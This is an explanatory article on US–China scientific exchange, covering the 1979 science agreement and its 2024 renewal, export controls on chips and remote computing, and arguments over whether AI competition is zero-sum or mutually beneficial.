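# US–China scientific exchange and whether AI competition is zero-sum

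## How the two countries exchange science, and what zero-sum means

Scientific exchange between the United States and China is the movement of people, papers, data and software between their universities, laboratories and companies. It has taken place under a government agreement since 1979, and by the mid-2010s it had become the largest scientific partnership between any two countries. They are now also the main rivals in artificial intelligence (AI), which has commercial and military uses and whose basic methods came largely from open research.

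Officials and scholars disagree about whether the AI competition is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. Those who believe it is zero-sum tend to see sharing research results as helping an opponent. Others argue that exchange benefits both countries, and still others would restrict only a short list of sensitive fields.

### The channels of exchange

Co-authored papers are the easiest form of exchange to count. US scientists write more papers with colleagues in China than with colleagues in Germany, Japan or the United Kingdom, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress. The partners also share data, samples and methods, and learn what the other laboratory can do. *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* (Simon and Wagner, 2025), a Quincy Institute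 paper that argues for continued engagement, describes a division of labour in which the American side brought frontier knowledge and strong research universities, while the Chinese side brought large datasets, unusual research problems and a growing supply of trained scientists.

People carry practical knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to make a difficult one work. Far more students go from China to the United States than the other way. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States had 124,350 Chinese graduate students in 2023, a quarter of all its foreign graduate students, compared with a reported 469 American students in China. Some Chinese graduates stay to work in American laboratories and others take their training home, so the same student can benefit the United States in one year and China in another. Researchers also meet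 at conferences to present results, compare notes and recruit. One of the most important in AI is NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, which was the subject of a US–China dispute in 2026.

Companies from each country also run laboratories in the other. Microsoft opened one in Beijing in 1998, now called Microsoft Research Asia. In 2015 four researchers there published the residual network, a design in which each block of a neural network adds a correction to its input instead of computing a new output. This made it practical to train networks more than a hundred layers deep, and most large language models still use this technique. The result is hard to credit to one country, because an American company paid for the work, researchers in Beijing did it, and anyone could read the paper.

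The last channel, open publication, needs no contact between the two sides. Anyone can read a published paper, and anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, an AI model whose developer releases its trained parameters. Chinese companies have released many of the strongest open-weight models, and American companies distribute them. In October 2026 Amazon's cloud service began offering GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, and Microsoft already offered R1, a model from the Hangzhou company DeepSeek, according to the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times (2026). The same article cites a Bloomberg report that a team at Meta used Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in training one of Meta's own systems. To stop this kind of exchange, a government has to restrict publication at home or use in the other country, and both are much harder than stopping a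 student at the border or putting conditions on a grant.

### From the 1979 agreement to the downturn

President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed the Science and Technology Agreement on 31 January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. It was the first major agreement between the two governments. Washington wanted ties with China largely as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. In the 1980s and 1990s its aim shifted towards drawing China into the international system and influencing its development.

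The agreement sets the terms on which government agencies make their own arrangements, including who owns the resulting inventions, but it doesn't require any particular project. The Congressional Research Service counts roughly 30 agency-level protocols and 40 sub-agreements under it, in fields from agriculture to nuclear safety. *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the cooperation with a long-running study that helped prevent millions of birth defects and with influenza surveillance that improved the seasonal vaccine.

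Other projects led to disputes. The US–China Clean Energy Research Center, which the two governments set up in 2009, involved more than 1,000 people from American universities, national laboratories and industry. Officials on both sides praised it, but some American companies complained that it gave away foundational intellectual property and strengthened Chinese competitors in electric vehicles. In 2017 US patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents linked to projects under the agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, the patents' Chinese owners had commercialised them without commercial benefit to the United States. The first Trump administration added new terms on intellectual property when it renewed the agreement in 2018.

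Most of the growth in joint research happened in universities, outside these government projects. Simon and Wagner find that papers with authors in both countries increased at double-digit rates every year from 2005 to about 2017. By the mid-2010s, American officials were growing more worried about espionage and about civilian research with military uses, and the Chinese government was setting out to depend less on foreign technology. Joint papers peaked in 2017 and have since fallen by about a fifth. The fall roughly coincides with the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022 and investigated many academics. The pandemic then cut travel and contact further.

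### The renewal of December 2024

The agreement's five-year term ran out in August 2023. The two governments extended it twice, for six months each time, while they negotiated, but it lapsed on 27 August 2024. On 13 December 2024 they signed a protocol renewing it. *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that China's Ministry of Science and Technology said the new term was five years from 27 August 2024. The renewal therefore covers the gap and runs to August 2029.

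There is some confusion about what the agreement excludes. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. and China renew science and tech pact* (2024) quotes the US State Department's description, which limits the agreement to "government-to-government cooperation in basic research on areas of mutual benefit". The department gave data from earthquake sensors as an example and added that the agreement "does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies". It did not name AI in that sentence, but "critical and emerging technologies" is the US government's standard category for technologies such as AI and quantum computing. The Chinese state magazine Beijing Review likewise listed AI, semiconductors and quantum computing as excluded, and climate, oceanography, geology, influenza and air quality as fields that remain.

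The economist Stephen Roach goes further in *From Russia With Love*, an essay in favour of more collaboration. He dates the signing to 31 December and describes the new version as excluding universities and private companies as well as AI. The date is wrong, since both governments announced the signing on 13 December. He is right about the agreement's coverage, but being excluded from the agreement does not mean being banned from collaborating. Earlier versions expressly covered cooperation between universities and other bodies outside government. The new one covers only government agencies, and The Washington Times (2024) reported that it does not explicitly endorse work between companies or universities. A professor in Michigan and a professor in Beijing can still write a machine-learning paper together without breaching it, though they must comply with export controls and the terms of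 their grants, as before.

Private participants do lose some protection. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), a commentary by a specialist in Chinese intellectual property law, objects that the new text leaves them unprotected, although they are often more exposed than officials when relations are bad. The practical effect is uncertain. CSIS points out that the US government had always read the agreement as governing only its own work, whereas the Chinese government took it as support for scientific cooperation in general. The narrowing is therefore more likely to discourage Chinese university administrators than American ones, if it discourages anyone.

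American negotiators also obtained some additions. Each government is to use its "best efforts" to let the other's researchers and equipment in and out promptly, and neither should arbitrarily detain a visiting scientist or impose an exit ban, which stops a person from leaving the country. A new annex covers data sharing. Simon and Wagner read these changes as making reciprocity a requirement rather than a hope, and they stress a commitment to set up binding dispute resolution. But the terms on access and detention use the weaker wording "best efforts" and "should", so a scientist under an exit ban would have little to enforce.

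Fourteen Republican members of Congress opposed the renewal and asked the Biden administration to leave the decision to the incoming president. In mid-2025, CSIS still described cooperation between the two governments as highly constrained.

### What is open, narrowed and closed in December 2026

The agreement governs a small part of the exchange. Visa rules, grant conditions, export controls and data laws govern most of the rest, and each government has written its own. The table lists the main measures and their dates.

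| Channel | State | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| US visas for Chinese students and researchers | Narrowed | A presidential proclamation of 2020 bars graduate students and researchers with ties to China's programme for military use of civilian technology. In 2025 the State Department threatened to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas (CSIS). |
| US research funding | Narrowed | Guidance of 2025 barred recipients of National Institutes of Health grants from passing money to collaborators in any foreign country (CSIS). |
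| US investment in China | Narrowed | A Treasury rule of January 2025 bans some investments in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology and requires investors to report others. |
| Advanced chips | Narrowed | Chinese companies need a US licence wherever they operate. Since January 2026 officials have reviewed applications for certain chips case by case (Global Times). |
| Remote computing | Narrowed | Since 19 November 2026 large-scale rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies has required a licence. |
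| US federal use of DeepSeek | Closed | Orders of 2026 remove it from civilian, defence and intelligence procurement. |
| Private US use of Chinese models | Open | No general federal ban. |
| Travel from China | Narrowed | Chinese authorities told leading AI researchers and founders in early 2025 to avoid visiting the United States, according to press reports. |
| Data from China | Narrowed | The Data Security Law of 2021 has made it harder for foreign researchers to work with Chinese data (CSIS). |

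The newest rule covers remote computing. A company that wants to train a large AI model can buy chips or rent time on chips in somebody else's data centre. US export controls already stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips without a licence, but they were much less clear about renting. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the controls because the seller ships nothing to the customer. A Chinese developer that could not import these chips could therefore use them in a third country.

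The new rule requires a licence when a supplier knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a threshold amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined speed. That is the maximum output of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 processors, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A research group that rents a few dozen chips stays far below the threshold, and the commercial recommender systems that online shops and social media use are exempt. Operators already above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), officials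 will judge applications case by case, so how far the rule closes the channel will depend on how many they approve.

The measures against DeepSeek are stricter but much narrower. On 24 July 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed an order, made public by the department in October, requiring civilian agencies to remove the company's products and stop buying them. The order also covers other companies' products that incorporate DeepSeek's technology. The department cited the storage of users' data in China and security flaws in the software, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. Defence and intelligence agencies have separate orders that define what they cover more narrowly, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). None of these orders binds private businesses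 or individuals, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes of the civilian order. An American software company may sell a product built on a DeepSeek model to a bank, but not to the Department of Agriculture.

Chinese restrictions are harder to list because many are informal. Simon and Wagner report that some universities have quietly discouraged staff from writing papers with American colleagues in sensitive fields, and that scientists who used to favour collaboration now see a risk in speaking up for it. The Congressional Research Service lists complaints that predate the present rivalry over AI, including that China withheld influenza strains that American vaccine makers needed, and that in 2019 it cut off access to US-funded coronavirus work in Wuhan.

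### Zero-sum, positive-sum and relative gains

A situation is zero-sum if whatever one side gains, the other loses, so both can't end up better off. In a poker game among friends, for example, the money one player wins comes from the others. The name comes from game theory, where the gains and losses in such a situation add up to zero in every possible outcome.

A situation is positive-sum if some arrangement would leave both sides better off. Suppose one neighbour owns a ladder and the other a drill. If they lend to each other, both can finish their repairs without buying a second tool. The term does not imply that they benefit equally or that they will agree to lend.

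A side's relative gain is how much it gains compared with its rival, while its absolute gain is how much it gains in total. For example, if two colleagues receive pay rises, one of $2,000 and the other of $5,000, both are richer. But if they are bidding against each other for the same house, the one with the smaller rise may be worse off than if neither had received a rise.

The house example applies to science because it shows that one exchange can be positive-sum by one measure and zero-sum by another. If a joint research programme is worth 3 units to the United States and 5 to China, both gain in absolute terms. But if each government cares only about its lead over the other, the United States scores 3 − 5 = −2 and China scores 5 − 3 = +2, for a total of zero. The total is zero whatever the starting numbers, since each side's lead is the other's deficit.

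Real governments presumably care about both things. If the American government subtracts from its own gain some weight *k* times the amount by which China gains more, the programme is worth 3 − 2*k* to it, so it should accept when *k* is below 1.5 and refuse when *k* is above. Two officials can agree on who learns what from the programme and still disagree about whether to join if they put different values on *k*. An official who expects a technological lead to bring lasting power over the rival will set *k* higher than one who expects both countries to go on trading and publishing much as before.

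Race framing means describing AI development as a race between the two countries that one will win and the other will lose. The term does not imply that the description is accurate or inaccurate. Race framing is narrower than talk of competition because a race has a finish line. Two carmakers, by contrast, can compete for a century, taking customers from each other while both make money, without either of them winning.

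## The case that AI is a contest only one country can win

After a summit with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in September 2026, President Trump told reporters that he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more. Two weeks earlier, he had said he wanted to keep that lead because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

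Being ahead is not by itself a reason to stop sharing. A country that led in cancer research would lose little if its rival's doctors read the results. The case against exchange in AI needs further premises, and in its strongest form it runs like this:

1. The country with the best AI will have the greater military and economic power.
2. A lead in AI may grow, and could become a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals lastingly.
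3. Know-how flows mainly from the leader to the follower, and the United States is the leader.
4. The Chinese state can direct civilian research to military use.
5. Exchange therefore helps China more than it helps the United States, so the United States should restrict it.

A government that accepts all this will care so much about relative gains that it turns down joint projects that would benefit both countries.

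### How a lead could become decisive

Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger wrote in a 2025 Wall Street Journal opinion article, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, that AI "will likely become the most powerful and strategic technology in history". Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and Pottinger was a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term.

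Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) gives a concrete case. In April 2026 the company gave selected partners a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. The company also expects advanced models to speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so the country ahead in AI would also pull ahead in other technologies.

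The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for advantages that would let their holder achieve "complete world domination". The route usually proposed is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors.

Whether this makes a lead grow depends on how much it speeds up progress. Suppose two countries are six months apart and each doubles the ability of its AI every year. The follower reaches every level six months late, and the leader's AI is always about 1.4 times as capable. Now suppose that better AI makes research faster, so that each doubling takes half as long as the one before: a year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. After 22½ months the leader has completed four doublings. The follower, 16½ months in, hasn't finished its second, and the leader's AI is now more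 than four times as capable. The example assumes that nothing, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, slows the leader down, and that the follower can't copy the leader's advances.

Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* applied this reasoning to chips. He expected AI that was smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. If China could not get them, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time, and they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. If China could get them, both countries would have powerful AI. Amodei considered this balance dangerous too and did not expect it to last, because he thought China could put more talent, money and attention into military uses and had a larger industrial base to build on.

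Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, says the case for racing depends on four claims. Such a decisive AI must be possible, American dominance must be good, the United States must be able to build the system soon enough, and racing must still be the best choice after China reacts. Advocates usually argue for the last claim and take the others for granted. Mateusz most doubts that the United States could build the system in time. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still could not impose the governments it wanted, and China is much closer to it in strength than any of them were.

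Those wars are good evidence that superior power does not bring control over another country, but they are weaker evidence against a more limited worry. Even if neither the United States nor China could ever rule the other, a large lead in AI could still decide a war over Taiwan or the terms of a treaty.

### What flows to China, and what the army can do with it

There is reasonable evidence that Chinese developers depend on following American ones. ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, puts Chinese models six to seven months behind the best American ones and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers could not follow. It compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. A follower knows which methods worked and can skip the expensive failures.

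Most of this help does not come from scientific exchange, though. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list smuggled chips, practice tasks bought from the companies that also supply American labs, espionage, returning researchers and distillation (training one model on another's outputs), which they single out as especially important. Only the returning researchers resemble the exchange that universities defend. ChinaTalk adds published descriptions of promising techniques. A government could therefore accept that knowledge flows mostly towards China and still conclude that ending joint papers would do little to reduce that flow.

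The military argument starts with the fact that the same AI can serve civilians and armies. A method that keeps delivery drones from colliding will do the same for attack drones. Anthropic reports that the Chinese army already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It also claims that a government could field a new capability "in weeks, not years". If that's right, neither an American working with a civilian laboratory in China nor their Chinese colleague can know where the results will end up.

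In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes the claims that AI will transform armies quickly and that China has an advantage. He found that electricity took decades to transform armies and mattered mainly in communications, transport and logistics rather than in weapons. He also found that China is well behind the United States at sharing technology, facilities and staff between military and civilian industry. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

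Ding's evidence weakens the claim that China would win from a position of equality. It is less reassuring about particular discoveries, because an army that adopts most technology slowly can still quickly use a new way to break into computers. Ding sees "some validity" in the worry that Chinese rules on reporting software flaws would give the government early access to a model like Mythos, though he thinks it is unclear whom the rules cover. AI might also help with its own adoption, which the technologies in his historical cases could not do.

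### Total victory and a lead worth protecting

Some people who talk about winning the AI race mean that the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI will win permanently. This belief partly motivated the Biden administration's limits on chip sales, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America must win the AI war". It is unclear from the slogan whether Wang expected the victory to be permanent.

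An older, more modest version of the argument appeared in 2021, when the National Security Commission on AI, a body created by Congress, called on the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. A country can keep such a lead for decades without ever winning the contest outright.

David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's AI adviser in 2025 and still advises him, mostly doesn't hold the strong version, though he can sound as if he does. He defined victory as American companies having, say, 80% of the world market in five years, and defeat as the Chinese company Huawei having it, according to Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* (2025). His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan also said that "the metric is market share", in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). A month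 after the market-share remark, Sacks wrote that predictions of doom had been wrong, that five American companies were competing closely, and that the fear of one model dominating all others looked far-fetched, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).

But he has since spoken with more urgency. In June 2026 he said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead" and that "every month counts" (Moriarty, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026). In September he opposed an agreement with China to slow down, partly because he thought nobody could verify it, and warned against handing China "the whole ball game" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026).

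Anthropic expects "an ongoing contest for advantage" and rejects the idea of a finish line. It wants American models to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, but also supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety. Amodei wrote in 2025 that he wanted to deny China military dominance, not the benefits of AI in science and medicine. His main proposal is to withhold chips, which Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) described to a Senate committee as the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. These positions do not require researchers at American universities to stop writing papers with colleagues at Chinese ones.

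The two ideas of winning can lead to opposite policies. If winning means market share, it makes sense to sell American chips to China so that its developers keep using American technology. This is roughly the chipmaker Nvidia's position. But those sales work against the goal of staying ahead in capability, because they help China train better models. Trump has been open to selling China the H200, one of Nvidia's advanced chips, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

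A weakness of the modest version is that its holders rarely say how large a lead would be enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposes that American companies slow down to make AI safer without giving up the country's lead, which he wants to be "as large as possible". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead was far enough and found no one with a clear answer. Without a figure, a government has no way to decide when it is safe to relax, and protecting a lead becomes hard to tell apart from racing indefinitely.

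### Whether China is still behind

The argument assumes that the United States has more to teach than to learn. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat leading American systems on several tests and became the first Chinese model to top a ranking for coding web pages. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that Sacks called this "concerning". In the autumn a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a general test, against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence had measured a gap of 15% earlier in the year. If China is level or ahead in parts of the field, American researchers who stop talking to Chinese ones will miss some of what they discover.

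The usual reply is that such scores overstate Chinese models' abilities. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, compared an earlier model, DeepSeek V4, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
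| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting software in another language, not public (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Computer security challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

DeepSeek V4 nearly matched the American model on well-known tests but did much worse on the two that are not public, which developers can't easily prepare for. It was about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose and about eight months behind on those CAISI chose. CAISI is part of the US government, but it chose its tests before it saw the results, and its estimate is close to more recent ones from outside government. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests, well short of the year or more that Trump claimed.

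The United States has a much larger lead in chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that it has about 16 times China's AI computing power. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A company with more chips can run more experiments, and it doesn't have to publish what it learns. New limits on chips and distillation could widen the gap between American and Chinese models to as much as nine months, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

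This is a good answer to the claim that China has caught up, but it supports export controls and better security at AI companies much more than it supports limits on joint research. If the American lead rests on chips and unpublished know-how, open science gives away little of it.

### The Chinese counterpart

Chinese writers on technological security see their country as behind. They mainly fear dependence on a supplier who can cut China off, whereas American writers worry about leaks. At a Politburo meeting on AI in April 2025, Xi called for self-reliance, including in advanced chips and basic software. NDTV reports that Beijing has since avoided buying H200 chips in order to develop its own chip industry, even though Trump was willing to sell them.

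In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder other countries' innovation, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He also said Anthropic's and OpenAI's models could be used to attack Chinese infrastructure. Anthropic wrote something very similar about a Chinese Mythos.

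The market-share argument also has a Chinese version. In *China’s AI Strategy*, Di urges the government to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. A belief in total victory is harder to find. Mateusz found Chinese plans to lead in AI and to gain economic and military strength from it, but no clear statement that the Communist Party seeks AI that would let it dominate the world.

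Fear of American dominance can lead Chinese researchers to favour openness over secrecy. Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek, wrote in September 2026 that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) reports that his solution was to supply the best models openly and cheaply to everyone.

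## The case that scientific exchange benefits both countries

Most defenders of scientific exchange accept that China has gained a great deal from it, but say the United States has gained too. Denis Simon of the Quincy Institute wrote in Chatterjee, Teng and colleagues' *Sailing Sino-US relations with stabilizing levers* (2026), a set of short essays in the state-run China Daily, "The relationship was never a one-way transfer of knowledge." He credits Chinese students who stayed in the United States with much of the growth of its universities and technology companies, and those who went home with helping to build China's.

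### Ideas that both countries can use

Any number of laboratories can use the same method for training a model at once, which makes the method what economists call a non-rival good. A computer chip is a rival good, because only one data centre can use it at a time. Paul Romer shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for work that traced long-run growth to the non-rivalry of ideas.

Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, uses oral rehydration therapy to explain how many people can use the same idea without using it up. The therapy is water with salts and sugar in the right proportions, and it treats the dehydration that used to kill millions of children with diarrhoea. Each litre can be drunk only once, but the recipe can save any number of children without having to be discovered again.

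Suppose output *Y* depends on a stock of ideas *A* and a stock of objects *X*, such as laboratories, workers and materials, so that *Y* = *F*(*A*, *X*). A company can double its output by building a second, identical factory that follows the same instructions:

*F*(*A*, 2*X*) = 2*Y*

If its ideas double as well, output more than doubles:

*F*(2*A*, 2*X*) > 2*Y*

A country can add to *A* by inventing something or, usually more cheaply, by learning what another country has invented. Romer concludes more broadly in *Nobel Lecture* that people have reason to divide the world into "us" and "them" when they compete for a fixed stock of objects, but can gain materially from the presence of others when they live by ideas.

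One country's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for the other, but this isn't true of chips, electricity or researchers' hours. Sharing an idea can also harm the country that shares it. If only one army knows how to break into a certain computer system, it loses an advantage when an opposing army learns the method, even though the method works as well as before.

### Pooling results and dividing the work

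Suppose two countries run 100 experiments each, and 40 of them are the same. If they keep their results secret, each has 100. If they publish everything, each also gets the 60 that only the other ran, for a total of 160 distinct results. To avoid the 40 repeats and have 200 each, their scientists would also have to agree beforehand who would run what. According to Simon and Wagner, the United States kept some scientific exchanges going even during the Cold War, partly to avoid duplication.

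Some duplication is useful, because a second laboratory can catch the first one's mistakes. In 2025 Wu and colleagues, a group led from Fudan University in Shanghai, warned that some reported improvements in AI models' mathematical reasoning were unreliable, because the test questions had appeared in the models' training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the American non-profit Ai2, cites their paper. A flaw like this misleads everyone who builds on the results, so laboratories in both countries benefit when a laboratory in either one finds it.

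Pooling is worth more when the two sides are good at different things. In medicine, Chinese hospitals can provide large numbers of patients, and American laboratories bring expertise in molecular biology and computing. Simon and Wagner expect manufacturing to be the next important case. Perfecting methods such as printing metal parts takes long production runs, which are easier to arrange in China, while American researchers are strong in design and early development. In *Episode 12* of The News Items Podcast, Roach gave his impression that the United States may be slightly ahead in AI theory and algorithms, and China ahead in applications and data.

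Roach wants the United States and China to build things that neither could run alone. His model is the International Space Station, where Russia handles propulsion, the United States supplies solar power, and the two still work together despite the war in Ukraine. He proposes sharing the costs of very large projects in AI, quantum computing and nuclear fusion, so that leaving would be expensive for either side. A reader who replied to his essay objected that the space station was a single, bounded project, whereas AI is also an industry and a military technology. Both governments are also trying to reduce their dependence on each other, so they are unlikely to welcome a plan that relies on increasing it.

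### What AI developers took from each other

Modern AI has developed through American and Chinese researchers borrowing from each other. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese model that CAISI compared with GPT-5.5, describes a Transformer, the neural network design used in nearly all large language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. DeepSeek trained the model to predict several words ahead instead of one, an approach that Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta helped develop. It also used Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Keller Jordan and colleagues published it in 2024, and the Chinese company Moonshot then showed that it worked on much larger models.

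The best-known borrowing in the other direction is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that DeepSeek published in 2024 and used for its R1 model. R1 learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. OpenAI's method, the standard at the time, needs a second neural network to estimate how well the model is likely to do.

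GRPO doesn't use the second network, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains. The model answers the same question several times, and the method compares each answer's score with the group's average. For example, if one of four answers is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

Other researchers soon improved on GRPO, which divides the difference between each answer's score and the group's average by the spread of the group's scores. The spread is small when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, so very easy and very hard questions count for too much. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two revisions, Dr. GRPO, which drops this division, and DAPO, which among other changes allows the model to change more at each step. Researchers in Singapore developed Dr.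 GRPO, and researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University developed DAPO. These revisions are good evidence for publishing openly, but they did not depend on a link between China and the United States.

Everyday research now mixes American and Chinese tools. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied DeepSeek's method to Alibaba's Qwen models, using Nvidia chips and software from Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts open models. American companies also build products on Chinese models. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin gives the example of Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, which presented as its own a coding model it had adapted from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Graylin, who has spent 35 years in the technology business in both countries, argues that Chinese developers who publish their models are in effect doing development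 work for American companies.

Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Wire China that Western researchers invented the architecture behind today's models and that DeepSeek and Qwen had changed other practices in the industry. "We are enriched by the work of Chinese researchers and vice versa," he said.

American developers have only partly adopted Chinese techniques, though. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also credits DeepSeek with multi-head latent attention, which compresses what a model stores about the text it has read, so long documents take up less memory. Most American open-weight models do not use it, according to the cloud company DigitalOcean. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the designs of their leading models secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much they have borrowed from Chinese work.

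Because American developers keep more of their best work secret, they can legally study more of the best Chinese work than Chinese developers can of theirs. But borrowing between the two countries happened mostly through papers and downloads, and little of it needed a joint laboratory or a visa. This borrowing is therefore stronger evidence for the benefits of open publication than for those of other kinds of exchange.

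### Seeing what the other side is doing

Simon and Wagner call selective collaboration a "visibility mechanism". Scientists who work with a foreign laboratory learn what it can do, often before anything is published. An American group that compares techniques with a Chinese one, for instance, learns how advanced Chinese materials science is, even if the project never leads to a product. Simon and Wagner think the United States often learns more from such contact than from intelligence collection, but they do not measure this.

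According to Graylin, neither government had much idea of DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025, even though the company had published GRPO in 2024 and released V3, the model underlying R1, that December. Raschka, who writes technical comparisons of language models, notes that V3 attracted wide attention only after R1 came out. This work was public, but American officials needed someone who read Chinese research and could tell them that it mattered. Exchange helps to produce such people, and they may become more valuable, since Simon and Wagner report that Chinese scientists are publishing more in Chinese-language journals.

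Scholars at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing place more weight on avoiding misunderstanding. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) warns that a government may mistake an AI system's failure for an attack, and argues that regular talks between experts make such mistakes less likely. Xiao also argues that even cooperation against shared dangers becomes politically difficult if governments read every advance as a loss for one side. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Xiao's colleague Sun (2026) sees some constructive progress between the governments despite their intensifying competition. CISS says its project with American experts has produced three reports on what each side means by common AI terms.

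### When the rival gains more

Even if both countries gain from exchange, one can still object that its rival may gain more. Suppose the United States runs 150 experiments and China runs 50, 40 of which repeat American ones. If they share everything, each ends up with the results of 160 different experiments. The United States gains 10 results and China gains 110, which eliminates the American lead of 100.

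Defenders of exchange reply partly that the example is out of date. China now produces almost twice as many scientific papers as the United States, according to Simon and Wagner. Roach cites an Australian Strategic Policy Institute tracker that ranks China first in 66 of 74 important technologies. The tracker measures influential research, not products or weapons, but research results are what scientists exchange. The United States has more to gain from sharing in fields where China does more of the new work. This reply is weaker for AI, where the best American models are still ahead.

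Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, accepts that relative gains matter. He grants that China benefits from American universities but argues that the United States has benefited more, mainly because most of the Chinese scientists who earned doctorates there stayed to work. His argument would be much weaker if most of them left.

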